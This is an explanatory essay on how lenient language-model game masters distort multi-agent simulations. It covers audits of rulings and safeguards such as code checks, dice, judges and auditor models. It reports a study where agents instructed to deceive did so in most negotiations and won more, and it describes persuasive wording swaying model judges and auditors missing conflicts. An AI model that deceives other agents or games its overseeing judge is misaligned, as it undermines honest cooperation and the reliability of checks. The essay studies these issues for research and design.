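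Suppose the game master lets the thief take the purse, although the crowd and the cord made failure more likely. A Dramatist may be delighted, because the thief now has money to spend and the merchant has a reason for revenge. A Simulationist can accept one lucky theft, but if the game master keeps ruling this way, merchants will face far more theft than the town's conditions would produce. If they stop coming to market, the cause is the game master's leniency, and the Simulationist learns little about how real markets fail.

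For an Evaluationist, the damage from leniency depends on whether it applies equally to all agents. If every agent's thefts succeed equally often, the contest treats agents alike, but it rewards a willingness to steal that a stricter world would punish. If success depends on wording, the top score may go to the agent that writes the most persuasive descriptions.

Vezhnevets and colleagues conclude that no single scenario can serve all three purposes equally well. A game master borrowed from a storytelling project may therefore make rulings that don't suit an experiment.

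Developers need the same care when they use simulations to produce training data for new models. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest using story scenarios to make models more creative, and realistic ones to teach them about cause and effect. Transcripts from a simulated town where nearly every theft succeeds might be useful as stories, but if a developer used them as realistic data, they would teach a model to overestimate how often theft succeeds.

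### When everything succeeds

Granting too much can also spoil a story. In *GMing*, a discussion on the tabletop forum EN World, one player recalls a late-night session without dice in which the narrator said yes to everything. It was fun for about 15 minutes, then dragged for another 15. The characters ended up as heroes, but the victory "felt hollow".

The same player compares it with a session in which the group happened to succeed on every dice roll. Every attempt succeeded in both sessions, but the player found the second far better because the characters could have failed. If that experience is typical, a Dramatist needs real uncertainty before a ruling, even when the ruling turns out well for the hero.

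Other players in the discussion had more success saying yes. One describes a game about three secret agents with conflicting loyalties. When one agent shot another, the game master allowed it, and then allowed the dying agent to shoot back. The rivalry created the danger that the hollow game had lacked, and the session lasted a couple of hours, though the player says similar games often petered out. Another contributor ran a session where the characters entered a myth and acted as gods. Saying yes to nearly everything suited the logic of the myth, but the contributor thought it might have failed entirely in a grittier game.

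## What leniency means for studies of cooperation

Suppose a researcher runs the market town for a month and reports that half of its dealings were honest. A lenient game master could have distorted that figure only through the outcomes it decided. If code rolls a die to settle each theft, the game master's leniency doesn't affect the result. If the merchant's agent has to accept a loan before any money moves, the game master can't grant the loan itself, though the merchant's agent may accept too readily.

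One simulation can combine these methods. For example, code might move the coins, while the merchant's agent agrees to the price and the game master rules on whether anyone saw the thief. A reader therefore has to check separately who decides the outcome of trades, thefts and acts of persuasion.

### The Concordia Contest

The contest that Smith and colleagues describe took place at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. It had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. The teams wrote code and prompts around Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, instead of training their own. Gemma 2 apparently ran the game master too, since Smith and colleagues name no other model.

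The agents entered the final evaluation without knowing the scenarios or the other characters. A language-model scorer awarded points for the outcomes the game master described, so a generous ruling could raise an agent's score even if the scorer made no mistakes.

The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score in a scenario, to 1, the highest. This score is not a cooperation rate. The organisers' summary, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, reports that 15 submissions beat the best ready-made agent. Smith and colleagues found that only five did significantly better than their baseline, the "rational agent".

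Smith and colleagues describe the contest's five settings but do not list the game master's decisions in each, so the last column of the table is an inference from their descriptions. Anyone could check it against the contest's published code.

| Setting | What the agents decide | What the game master could still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Reality show | Whether to cooperate in short games such as the prisoner's dilemma | Little, beyond reading each choice correctly |
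| Pub outing | Which pub to visit | What each friend learns about a sudden closure |
| Haggling | What price to offer or accept for fruit | Whether the merchants' words amount to a deal |
| Strike | Whether to strike or work | Whether the strike puts enough pressure on the boss |
| Village alliance | What to promise and whom to win over | Whether the villages keep their promises and hold off the raiders |

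Leniency probably mattered least in the reality show, where an agent can make the decisive move simply by choosing it. It could have mattered most in the village alliance, where a lot has to happen between an elder's promise and a joint defence.

In haggling, a price mentioned in conversation may be an offer, a guess or a remark about the market, so someone has to decide whether a deal exists. In one transcript, a merchant named Maeve said she had paid two coins each for some bruised apples, then offered them for one and a half and later for one and a quarter. If she was telling the truth, she was offering to sell at a loss. That would be a poor decision by the agent rather than a lenient ruling, because she made the offers herself. In another transcript, a merchant named Ivy made several polite offers and never got a deal.

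None of the five settings is about theft. The contest therefore provides little evidence on how readily a game master lets agents steal.

### Persuasion that failed

Agents did worse in scenarios that called for persuasion, which should have been easy if the game master had granted every attempt at it. Before the contest, Smith and colleagues labelled the settings with the skills they expected each to require. The average agent's expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario required persuasion, and the same was true of four other skills.

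The other characters could refuse, and the organisers had designed some of them to be stubborn. In the village alliance, an agent playing a character named Ella kept appealing for joint patrols and a common defence while others dismissed her. If the game master had simply written "the others agree", she would not have had to persuade them.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because haggling is the only setting in the published list of labels that doesn't require persuasion, so the comparison is largely between haggling and everything else. Scores in the other four settings may have been lower for unrelated reasons. The agents may also have argued their case without saying they had won, leaving the game master no claim of success to accept.

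The choice of model may also have helped. In the tests of CriticaLLM's judge, persuasive wording changed Gemma 2's decisions less often than those of the three other models. Still, the contest is evidence against the idea that game masters let every attempt at persuasion succeed, at least when the listener is an agent that can give its own response. A guard or shopkeeper without an agent is a different case, because the game master has to speak for them.

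### A housing market built twice

In *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*, Dizaji (2024) built similar economies in two ways, one with rules enforced by code and one with a Concordia game master. In both, three skilled builders and three novices use wood, stone and iron to build houses. These six agents can trade materials, finished houses or building skills.

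In the code version, agents buy and sell materials through an auction. The program rejects bids from agents that lack the coins and offers of goods the seller doesn't have. If one agent has offered a stone for three coins and another then bids eight, the program transfers three coins to the seller and the stone to the buyer. The agents choose from a fixed set of actions and write nothing, so they can't get a better result by arguing for it.

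In the Concordia version, the game master decides whether a trade took place, and a component then records each agent's possessions, skills, houses, trades, votes and taxes.

The two versions gave different results. Dizaji compared three forms of government, which differed in who decided how to invest the taxes. In the code version, the ratio of houses built to houses traded was highest when agents voted and the government carried out the result. In the Concordia version, when the government's goal was equality, building seemed highest if the government decided alone; when the goal was productivity, it seemed highest if each agent decided for itself.

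The difference cannot be attributed to the game master, because the agents also differed. The code version used agents that had learned by trial and error, while the Concordia version used prompted language models. Dizaji also ran each Concordia condition only once, so chance could explain much of the pattern. Dizaji mentions one hallucination in the final summaries of the Concordia runs but gives no error rate for the trades.

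The game master also set the taxes, with the goal of maximising either equality or productivity. A model instructed to raise productivity may be quicker to rule that an agent has built a house. A researcher might then credit the tax policy for extra houses that resulted from the rulings.

### Choosing an action and describing its effect

*Doing Things with Words* reports on 200 simulations in which the agent's choice comes before any ruling. In one scenario, one character asks another to open a window without knowing that the handle is broken. The listener knows it is broken and picks one of four responses. The right one is to explain that the window won't open.

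GPT-4o-mini often picked responses that did not fit what the characters knew. Leniency cannot explain these errors, because they happened before the game master ruled on anything. In a study of cooperation, the same design would show whether an agent chose to help, separately from how much good the game master then decided the help did.

The game master then wrote an event statement, and its checking component worked out the effects on each character. The researchers had the model rate the coherence of those effects from 1 to 5, and the highest average was 2.11. Two people checked the model's ratings.

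In one case, the game master left out a character's belief about his sister when it condensed the scene into an event statement. The verification component relied on that statement and produced an effect that did not fit the scene. A verification step can therefore fail because an earlier step left out relevant information.

An incoherent effect can distort a study of cooperation even when it isn't generous. Suppose a farmer helps with a neighbour's harvest, but the event statement omits this help. The neighbour never learns of the favour and does nothing in return. A researcher who looks only at the neighbour's behaviour would mistake this for ingratitude.

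### Fixed rules and free negotiation

In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a war game based on Risk, no language model rules on the players' actions. On its turn, an agent picks from a menu of actions and a program carries out the choice. Four players compete for 12 territories, each trying to be the first to control two regions named in a secret objective.

Dice rolls determine the outcome of attacks, so nothing the attacking agent writes can change its odds. When each side rolls one die, the attacker wins on 15 of the 36 possible rolls, or 42% of the time, because ties go to the defender.

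Players can also negotiate in private, where the affected player decides whether persuasion works. Deals are not binding, so an agent that promises to reinforce a neighbour must still choose to spend its own tokens on it. The researchers used a language model to identify deals in the conversations and a program to check from later moves whether players kept them. A language model also judged which negotiations involved deception. Mistakes in either task could distort the reported rates of deals and deception but could not change who won.

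The agents were easy to persuade. They reached a deal in 94% of negotiations. Human players reached deals less often, though the paper gives their rate as 73.5% in one place and 83.5% in another. The agents accepted 68% of their deals without a counteroffer, compared with 56% for humans, but chance could explain that difference.

Cooperation helped agents win this game. They won 22.2% of games under normal conditions but 12.3% when they could not negotiate. Deception also helped. When O'Neill and colleagues told the agent to deceive other players if necessary, it deceived in 83% of its negotiations instead of 21%, and won 32.7% of its games.

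Deceivers therefore gained even without a lenient game master. Swindlers in a simulated market town may prosper because the game master rules generously or because the other agents are gullible, and the final balances look the same either way. To tell which, the researcher needs a record of who accepted each offer.

### Counting attempts as well as successes

Many simulations report only what happened, such as the number of thefts. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) is a system that builds games to draw out behaviours such as betrayal and sabotage. Its scoring is more informative because it records separately whether a player attempted the behaviour, fully executed it and succeeded.

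For the thief in the market town, reaching for the purse is the attempt, cutting it free is the execution, and getting away with the coins is the success.

Counting attempted thefts instead of successful ones can reverse a conclusion about which agents are more honest. Suppose agents steal 30 purses in each of two towns, but 30% of 100 attempts succeeded in the first town and 75% of 40 attempts succeeded in the second. Agents in the first town tried to steal two and a half times as often.

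Agents that have watched thefts succeed may attempt more of them, so the number of attempts can reflect the game master's leniency as well as the agents' honesty. Comparing only the attempts made before agents have seen any rulings would reduce this problem.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied a game master's leniency and measured the effect on cooperation. The claim that lenient rulings make agents cooperate less is therefore a prediction from the payoffs. The contest did not compare game masters, and Dizaji changed both the agents and the method of ruling.

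A direct test would keep the agents, scenario and prompts the same and change only the success rate. For example, code could randomly decide whether each attempted theft succeeds, with a 30%, 55% or 95% chance of success, and the game master would only narrate the result. Each rate would give the farmers a different game, so if the agents responded to the payoffs, they would attempt theft more often as the rate rose.

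The test should also run long enough for agents to learn the rate from experience, and include a condition that states the rate in the prompt. If agents responded only when the prompt stated the rate, their lack of response otherwise would be due to not noticing the leniency rather than not caring about it.

A researcher could also rerun the Concordia Contest, since Smith and colleagues released its code and the submitted agents. All 25 agents could play under a strict and a lenient game master, and the researcher would compare the two rankings. Each game master would need several runs because the rankings are already unstable. MegaMind had the highest rating in the main evaluation but the lowest of the six agents in the final. The eventual winner had placed fourth in the main evaluation by one ranking method and eighth by another.

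### An audit of rulings

Researchers can measure how lenient their game master is without simulating a whole society. They can give it pairs of attempts that differ in one important fact and count how many of each kind succeed. The table gives an example for each type of move.

| Attempt | Plausible version | Implausible version |
|---|---|---|
| Theft: "I take the silver cup" | The cup is on a crowded stall | The cup is in a locked chest, and the thief has no key or tools |
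| Trade: "I buy the mule for twenty coins" | The buyer has twenty-five coins | The buyer has ten coins |
| Persuasion: "I talk the merchant into a loan" | The borrower has always repaid the merchant | The merchant has just caught the borrower cheating |

The wording of the attempt stays the same within each pair because Chen and colleagues showed that a persuasive description alone can change a ruling. A second set of cases could vary the wording and hold the facts constant.

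Researchers need to decide how often each attempt should succeed before they see any rulings. A buyer with ten coins should never get a mule that costs twenty. A theft from a crowded stall could succeed or fail, so they need to set a target success rate, such as 30%, perhaps by asking experienced human game masters. Without a target, they can't tell whether a 60% success rate means the game master is lenient or the theft is easy.

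For attempts to trade or persuade, the audit should have a category besides success and failure for rulings in which the game master answers for a merchant played by another agent. These rulings are errors even if the answer is no. The audit should also record how often the game master accepted on the merchant's behalf.

The audit should report all six success rates instead of an average. A game master that allowed every plausible attempt and refused every implausible one would have the same 50% average as one that tossed a coin each time.

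The number of rulings determines how precise each rate is. If *s* is the observed success rate and *n* is the number of independent rulings, the standard error, which measures the typical size of the sampling error, is

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

For 100 rulings at a rate of 0.5, the standard error is the square root of 0.25/100, or 0.05. The 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, from 40% to 60%. Halving the error takes four times as many rulings, so a range of 45% to 55% requires 400.

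One hundred rulings per version, or 600 in total, would be enough to detect severe leniency but not always enough to predict its effects. If 62 of 100 plausible thefts succeed against a target of 30%, the true success rate is probably between roughly 52% and 72%, so the game master is clearly too lenient. But the farmers' game becomes a prisoner's dilemma above 70%, and 100 rulings would be too few to establish whether the rate is that high. With 150 rulings and the same observed rate, the upper end of the range would fall just below 70%.

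Comparing the success rates of two types of move takes more data than estimating one rate. If thefts and trades each succeed about half the time, with 100 rulings on each, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points. A gap of 10 points could easily be chance, while a gap of 15 probably isn't.

The formula is also misleading when no attempt succeeds. If the game master refuses all 100 impossible trades, the calculated error is zero, which suggests a certainty that the data don't support. A game master that wrongly allowed 3% of such trades would still have about a 5% chance of refusing all 100.

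Repeated rulings on the same scene provide less information than rulings on different scenes. Suppose an audit uses 20 scenes with five rulings each, and the correlation between rulings on the same scene is 0.5. The 100 rulings provide about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the standard error at a rate of 0.5 rises from 0.05 to about 0.09. It would be better to use 100 scenes written by several people or models, since the failure rates in Chen and colleagues' test depended heavily on which model had written the material.

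If a simulation includes theft, the audit should also cover victims' attempts to take their goods back, because the farmers' payoffs depend on how often those attempts succeed.

The audit should use the same model, prompt and components as the simulation. Changing any of them calls for a new audit, because in Chen and colleagues' test even successive versions of the same company's model differed in how often they skipped a required roll.

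## Ways to constrain rulings, and what they cost

An audit can show that a game master grants too many thefts, but it doesn't prevent more of them. To change the rulings, a designer can give part of the decision to ordinary code or to the other agent involved, or have language models work through it in separate steps.

The theft in the market town is a test case for each method. The thief writes, "I take the merchant's purse and slip away unseen." Suppose the purse hangs from the merchant's belt and holds twelve coins, a separate agent plays the merchant, and 30% of such thefts should succeed. Any of the four permissive errors could spoil the ruling, and they need different safeguards.

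| Error | How it could happen with the purse | Safeguard aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing the impossible | The merchant left his purse at home, but the thief gets it anyway | Code that checks who has what, and where |
| Treating the uncertain as certain | The purse comes away without any test | Odds that are fixed before a random draw |
| Enlarging the effect | The thief also leaves with the day's takings | Code that moves the twelve coins and nothing else |
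| Deciding for another agent | The merchant notices and lets the thief keep the purse | A question to the merchant's agent |

### Removing the claimed outcome

*Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* (2026) treats whatever a player types as a proposal. A manager reads it together with the current state of the world and selects what to carry out:

$$\nu: W \times (\mathcal{C} \cup \{\bot\}) \to \mathcal{H}^*$$

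*W* is the set of possible world states, *C* is the set of commands a player could type, and ⊥ means that the player does nothing. *H*\* is the set of finite sequences of operations, such as actions and events. The manager, ν, may select an empty sequence, which leaves the world unchanged. The thief's sentence might lead to "the thief reaches for the purse" and then "the merchant turns round". The thief can no longer add events directly to the town's history, but a lenient manager can still select an operation that gives the thief the purse.

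Ian Bicking's text adventure Intra applies the same principle to wording by rewriting players' input as attempts. One call to a language model turns "open the door" into "Player attempts to open the door", and a later call decides what happens. The purse sentence would become something like "The thief attempts to take the merchant's purse without anyone noticing", so the later call would not include the claim that the thief slipped away.

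Bicking added this rewriting step to make the game less suggestible, but he reports no test of it. It may remove the less harmful part of a persuasive sentence. Chen and colleagues found that models gave way to spurious reasons far more often than to bare claims of success. If the thief writes that the market noise will cover the sound of cutting the cord, a rewriter that deletes only claims of success will leave that argument in place.

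A stricter rewriter could reduce every attempt to an action and a target, but it would also delete details that ought to improve the odds, such as an accomplice who knocks over a barrel to distract the merchant. Researchers could measure the benefit of rewriting by passing the four phrasings from Chen and colleagues' test through a rewriter and checking whether the failure rates converge.

### A fixed menu

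A designer can also stop asking agents to describe their attempts in sentences. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* describes a design in which the game master can ask an agent for free text, a number or a choice from a list. If the list is "buy cloth", "take the purse" and "walk on", every agent that chooses to steal makes the same attempt, so writing well no longer helps it succeed.

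Even with a menu, a game master that rules on "take the purse" by its own judgement may treat an uncertain theft as certain. The war game based on Risk avoids this because a program works out the result of every action on the menu. Neither study compared rulings with and without a menu, so a menu's effect on leniency is unknown.

A menu also leaves out actions the designer did not think of, such as the two farmers' plan to share a guard dog. And it may change what agents try to do, since listing theft can suggest it to an agent that would never have thought of stealing. If the menu omits theft, every agent looks honest because none of them can steal.

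### Checking possessions in code

*PAYADOR* (Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2025) keeps the free text and checks its consequences. In an example it gives from the game AI Dungeon, a police officer reaches for a bazooka and finds that he doesn't have one. The player then writes that he takes it from the right pocket of his bag, and the game accepts this.

PAYADOR stores the world as items, locations and characters. Each character has a location and an inventory, and each location has a list of connected places and blocked passages. It stores looser details, such as a hammer being only a toy, as short sentences. On each turn, the code writes out what the player can see or reach. A language model reads this with the player's input and predicts which objects moved, which passages opened and whether the player went anywhere. The code then applies the predicted changes that fit the stored world.

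In one of PAYADOR's worked examples, a character who owned only an apple tried to put "the bazooka I have" on the floor, and the model predicted that a bazooka was now in the hall. The code found no bazooka in her inventory and changed nothing. In another, the model let a player walk into a locked kitchen without a key. PAYADOR records that a passage is blocked but not what would open it, so the code could not overrule the model. Góngora and colleagues give no error rates.

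This check would stop the theft if the merchant had left his purse at home. If the purse is on his belt, moving it to the thief's inventory breaks no rule, and the theft succeeds whenever the model predicts that it will. The check would also allow the thief to take the day's takings, because they exist too. To prevent that, the code would have to tie each attempt to one named item and block the transfer of anything else.

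The narration in the bazooka example was also wrong, because it said that the bazooka fell on the floor even though the code had rejected that change. PAYADOR builds its next prompt from the stored world, so the mistake soon stops affecting the game master. In a simulated town, however, other agents read the narration. A merchant who reads that his purse is gone may call the guard while the code still lists the purse on his belt. The narrator should therefore write only after the code has checked the change.

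Strict records also exclude things a game master would sensibly add, such as a blacksmith in a large city. Góngora and colleagues had a model invent a new item in PAYADOR's format, which suggests that a model could add the blacksmith to the records before anyone deals with him. The code would then treat him like any other character.

### When the check runs, and who may change what

Concordia's original design lets each of the game master's components update both before and after the game master writes the event statement. A check on how much money a merchant has should run before the statement is written. A later check could show that the merchant had only five coins after the town's history already recorded the theft of twelve. In one of the library's examples, agents trade magic beans for money and a component tracks their inventories, but the 2023 paper does not report how many invalid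 trades this component stops.

Even an early check may be only advisory. In the later version that Vezhnevets and colleagues describe, many components supply information and one component decides. If the deciding component is a language model, it can rule that a theft succeeds even when another component has reported that the purse is on a chain. To prevent the theft every time, the designer has to write code that blocks it.

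The check can also fail when the game master processes several agents' turns at once. Concordia can do this, which saves a lot of time, but its designers warn that it often causes inconsistencies. If two thieves reach for the purse at the same moment, both might pass the check, because the purse is still on the merchant's belt when each check runs.

Huang, Li and Fang (2026), in *Orchestrated Reality*, add permissions. In their design, a model writes the narration together with a list of proposed changes to the world, and code tests each change:

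$$\text{Valid}(\delta) = \text{SchemaOK}(\delta) \land \text{PermOK}(\delta) \land \text{RuleOK}(\delta)$$

δ is one proposed change, and ∧ means "and". The change must have the right format, the character must have permission to alter that record, and the rules of the game must allow it. A player may change their own location by walking into a public tavern, for example. A thief without permission to edit the merchant's record could not write the merchant's forgiveness into it.

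Permissions can let a theft create money. Stealing the merchant's purse requires subtracting twelve coins from the merchant's balance and adding twelve to the thief's. The design tests these two changes separately and applies those that pass, so if the thief may edit only his own balance, he gains twelve coins and the merchant loses none. A designer can avoid this by making the transfer a single change that passes or fails as a whole.

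About five people tested the system informally over three months. Huang and colleagues picked out 15 incidents that show it working, but their trial comparisons with simpler systems were too small to measure any benefit. The code does not check the narration, and details that are not in the records can change between turns. In one 24-turn session, a character's missing finger moved from one hand to the other and back.

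### Asking questions in a fixed order

Code can find out whether the purse is there, but somebody still has to judge how hard it is to steal. Intra's second model receives the situation, the rewritten attempt and a random dice roll, and answers seven questions:

1. Is the action possible, and does the player perform it personally?
2. Is it trivially easy?
3. What happens if it succeeds?
4. What happens if it fails?
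5. How difficult is it, on a scale from very easy to very hard?
6. Does it succeed?
7. Do the game's instructions attach a change of state to that result?

Bicking wanted the model to commit to its early answers before it reached the later questions. By question 6, it has already described the cord holding and the merchant turning round, so failure is a concrete possibility. Question 1 should also stop a player from deciding what the merchant does.

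The purse example shows some gaps in the questions. Question 2 lists picking things up as an action that should always succeed, and a generous model might count taking a purse as picking something up. Question 6 lets the model decide by the dice roll or by the plot. The prompt also includes the roll, so the model sees it before rating the difficulty and could call the theft easy after a poor roll. A designer could close this gap by having code roll the die after the model answers question 5 and then compare the numbers itself.

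Many of Intra's rulings only add to the story and change no stored facts. Bicking describes the method without testing it, so nobody knows how much the questions reduce leniency.

### Setting the odds before the roll

In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) tested how rulings change with the method of setting the odds, using 378 actions from nine games of a scripted crisis exercise. Each action came with the player's own estimate of its chances and a list of points for and against. A 20-sided die settled the outcome. Epstein kept every original roll and changed only the method of setting the number it had to reach.

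The exercise's published rule turns the player's estimate into a difficulty:

$$\text{difficulty} = \text{round}\left(\frac{100 - \text{stated percentage}}{5}\right) + 1$$

It then adds a bonus to the roll equal to the number of points for minus the number of points against, capped at 3 either way. The player's resources can change the bonus further.

Suppose the thief claims a 60% chance of getting the purse. The difficulty is 9, and 12 of the die's 20 faces reach it, so the chance is 60%. But if the thief also lists three advantages (a noisy crowd, a sharp knife and a distracted merchant) and no drawbacks, the bonus is 3. A roll of 6 is then enough, which raises the chance to 75%. In the farmers' example, the change from 60% to 75% is the difference between a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma.

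The rule was generous in the exercise too, giving players an average chance of 74.3% when their estimates averaged 58.5%. Code therefore doesn't prevent leniency if it relies on the thief's own account. In the market town, the designer should calculate the odds from stored facts, such as the size of the crowd and which way the merchant is facing.

Epstein compared the rule with two looser methods. In one, a language model could adjust the rule's difficulty if it gave a reason, and in the other, the model set the difficulty itself. The table shows how many outcomes changed when the same model ruled a second time on the same actions with the same die rolls.

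| Who sets the difficulty | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The rule, adjusted by the model | 2.9% | 6.1% |
| The model alone | 15.9% | 13.5% |

The rule alone always gives the same result, but when the models could rule freely, about one action in seven came out differently the second time. Even when told to adjust the rule, the models differed. Gemini kept the rule's difficulty in 92.9% of cases and Opus in 16.4%.

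The models were sometimes more lenient than the rule and sometimes stricter. With the rule, 271 of the 378 actions succeeded. With a single model involved, the number ranged from 251 to 287. The exercise has no correct answers, so the experiment shows how stable each method is but not which one is right.

Dice don't limit how often a thief can try. If failure has no consequences, a thief with a 30% chance per attempt has a 66% chance of getting the purse within three tries. The code could keep the failed result until something relevant changes, such as the merchant falling asleep. There is also little evidence that dice improve whole games, since the Labyrinth ratings were inconclusive.

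### Asking the other agent

If the merchant catches the thief, the merchant's agent should decide how to respond. In Concordia, the main game master can arrange this by handing the scene to a second, temporary game master, which runs a conversation between the two agents and returns the result. The game master can also ask an agent a yes-or-no question.

Under the rule for sales, if the thief offers to buy the purse for three coins, code moves the coins and the purse only after the merchant's agent says yes to that exact offer. Silence counts as no. This would stop the game master from accepting on the merchant's behalf.

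Theft needs a different rule, because the merchant never agrees to it. If every transfer required the owner's consent, nobody in the town could steal, and researchers couldn't learn which agents are honest. The code therefore has to treat trading and taking as separate actions. In a theft, the merchant's agent decides only how to respond after noticing it.

Whether the thief is "unseen" depends on whether the merchant notices. In Intra, code lets characters learn only of events in their own room, and it can hide some of those, such as private conversations. A merchant at his stall would therefore learn of the theft whatever the thief had written. That may be too strict for a crowded market, where people do lose purses without noticing. A second die roll could decide whether he notices, and its odds would matter because the farmers' victims could take their wheat back only if they knew who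 had it.

The code-run housing market and the Risk game both let players refuse deals, but neither study compared this with a game master that accepts deals for them. Asking players takes time, and they may never answer, but a limit on the number of rounds would keep a stalled conversation from holding up the town.

### A separate judge

CriticaLLM's judge screens each action before it reaches the narrator. Along with the action, the judge receives a description of the room, its current state and what the character can see.

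The system keeps relevant facts available to its models by attaching notes to squares on the map. When a player comes near a square, its notes go back into the narrator's prompt. If the merchant had chained his purse to the stall, a note recording this would reappear when the thief arrived. But the note would stay with the stall even if the merchant unchained the purse and took it home.

Six of the nine players said that the checks helped their immersion, and three said they did not. Six also felt that their choices had little or no effect on the game, and five felt that the game master mostly failed to understand their intentions. Berlaimont and colleagues attribute these problems to a conflict between protecting the plot and adapting it to the players, and to prompts that contained only recent actions. In a simulated town, the same conflict could lead a judge to reject an unusual bargain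 that both sides wanted.

A judge that can only allow or refuse an action is little help with an ordinary theft. Nothing forbids a thief from reaching for a purse, so the judge should allow the attempt, and the narrator may then let the theft succeed without a test.

In the third version of the solo game ChatRPG, a judge called the Examiner compares each action with a summary of the game so far and with a chart of the story, which shows what must happen before each new part opens. It can also search the text of the adventure before ruling. If a player "realizes" that he is talking to the king's brother, the Examiner looks up the king's family, finds that the king is an only child and disallows the action.

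The Examiner can allow an action, disallow it or allow it conditionally. Conditional permission lets the player try, but something will probably get in the way, and the instructions say such attempts usually fail. The verdict doesn't include odds, so a theft that could go either way would tend to fail. If a player keeps attempting an action that could break the game, the instructions suggest allowing it conditionally, with harmful consequences, so repeated attempts can change the verdict.

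Twelve people played an adventure with this version. None got past the main puzzle without solving it, and nearly all the required events took place. But the designers did not run the same adventure without the Examiner, so it is unclear how many improper actions the Examiner stopped. Players rated their autonomy at 2.03 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 2.67 for the previous version. The two versions had different players, and only the newer one had a fixed story, so the Examiner may not have caused the lower rating.

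### Checking the narration afterwards

A model can also check the ruling once the narrator has written it. Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, built such a check to test narrators in 100 stories based on films. After each reply, auditor models look for contradictions with the story's fixed rules and with a ledger of what is currently true. They also check that the narrator responded to what the player attempted. The narrator may block the action but has to explain the result. If the auditors find no conflict, they add new facts to the ledger and mark old ones that are no longer true.

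Narrators often failed when a player model looked for ways around the story. The best narrator, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models, got through 20 turns without a conflict in 42% of games. That is about a 4% chance of conflict per turn, if the risk was the same on every turn. Contradictions of established facts ended 40% to 68% of games, depending on the model.

These figures show that narrators need checking, but they don't measure how much a game would improve if the auditors could send replies back for correction. The auditors also raised false alarms, so Ma and colleagues required a second check to confirm each conflict. But that check can dismiss real conflicts. If the auditor catches 90% of real conflicts and the second check confirms 90% of those, 19% get through instead of 10%.

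When the narrator writes that a purse comes away in the thief's hand, an auditor can object if the purse is recorded in the ledger as being on a chain, but if it hangs from an ordinary cord, the easy theft contradicts nothing. Once the auditor accepts the theft, it becomes part of the ledger, and a later scene in which the merchant still has his purse would count as the error.

### After a refusal

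A game master also has to tell the player when an attempt has failed. ChatRPG's designers asked five experienced human game masters to rank six ways of doing this, then tested the game masters' top three and a flat refusal with the 12 players. The examples in the table apply each method to the purse, and the ratings are averages on a scale from −3 to 3.

| Response | What the thief might read | Appropriateness |
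|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | The purse does not come loose | −2.03 |
| More information | You notice that the merchant keeps a hand on his purse | 1.67 |
| Another character steps in | Your friend whispers that the guards know your face | 1.94 |
| Consequences | You picture the guards dragging you away | 2.19 |

The consequences took the form of a vision. Players saw what would have happened, and then the game still prevented the action.

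In a study of cooperation, the popular responses could distort the results. A thief who pictures his arrest pays no fine, but he has just read that stealing ends badly. If he then trades honestly, the researcher may be measuring the effect of that warning. A plain failure with the consequences the simulation specifies, such as a fine or an angry merchant, would be less entertaining but easier to interpret.

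### Treating the game master as a player

Military wargames have relied on human umpires for two centuries, and designers have long worried about the umpires' influence. Epstein draws on the wargame specialist Stephen Downes-Martin, who argues that the umpire is the "dominant player" because whoever decides how moves turn out controls the world everyone else sees. Downes-Martin concludes that analysts should study umpires' behaviour as they study the players'.

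In the market town, this means keeping a record of the game master's moves. For each theft, it would show who gained, who lost and what the game master assumed, for example that the merchant was looking away and no guard was nearby. Wargame researchers recommend recording such assumptions because umpires who lose track of them make rulings that break the game's own rules. The record would also let someone check later whether the merchant's agent was actually looking away. Epstein recommends the practice but did not test it, and a language model may be able to write a plausible reason for any ruling.

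Epstein tested a panel of four models from different companies and used the median of the difficulties they set. Compared with the rule, the panel turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so total successes rose by only 8, from 271 to 279. In a town, these changes would affect which thieves became rich, but an audit of success rates alone would have missed most of them.

The panel was also poor at signalling doubt. Its members could answer that they were not sure, but none did in 1,511 rulings. Their disagreements also didn't show which outcomes would differ from the rule's. A designer who wants a person to review doubtful thefts can't rely on the models to identify them.

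Some conclusions depend on very few rulings. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15. When Epstein had models make those rulings again, using four combinations of model and method, the finding changed every time. Another finding, which rested on 190 rulings, changed in only one of the four repeats, and only in one of nine games. If a researcher reports that theft drove the merchants out of the market, readers should know how many rulings that conclusion rests on.

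Epstein also recommends letting code score whatever it can and stating how much of the final score the judge controls. If the judge controls 15% of a score that is a simple sum, replacing the judge can move the score by at most 15%. The limit doesn't hold for wealth in a simulated town, where a thief can use stolen coins to buy a mule and earn more with it.

### Extra calls and shared mistakes

A basic ruling on an attempt to steal the purse takes one call to a language model. It takes six calls to rewrite the attempt, judge whether it is possible, rate its difficulty, ask the merchant's agent, narrate the result and audit the narration. Using a panel of four to rate the difficulty raises the total to nine. If 20 agents in a town each make 30 attempts a day, the full process takes 5,400 calls a day, compared with 600 for basic rulings. Running the code checks first avoids some of these calls,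 because code can reject an attempt to steal a purse that isn't there before the panel rates it.

Adding a second model call does not guarantee an independent check. Suppose the game master wrongly allows 20% of impossible thefts and a judge misses the same share. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of impossible thefts get past both. If both run on the same model and go wrong in the same cases, the judge catches none of the game master's errors and the figure stays at 20%. ChatRPG's designers decided against having the Examiner check the narrator's replies for a similar reason. Both work from the same information, so the designers expected the Examiner to repeat the narrator's reasoning.

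Wrongful refusals accumulate across independent checks. If six such checks each wrongly reject 5% of good proposals, together they reject about 26%. In the shared guard dog example, the farmers stopped proposing new deals once the game master refused more than 25% of their proposals.
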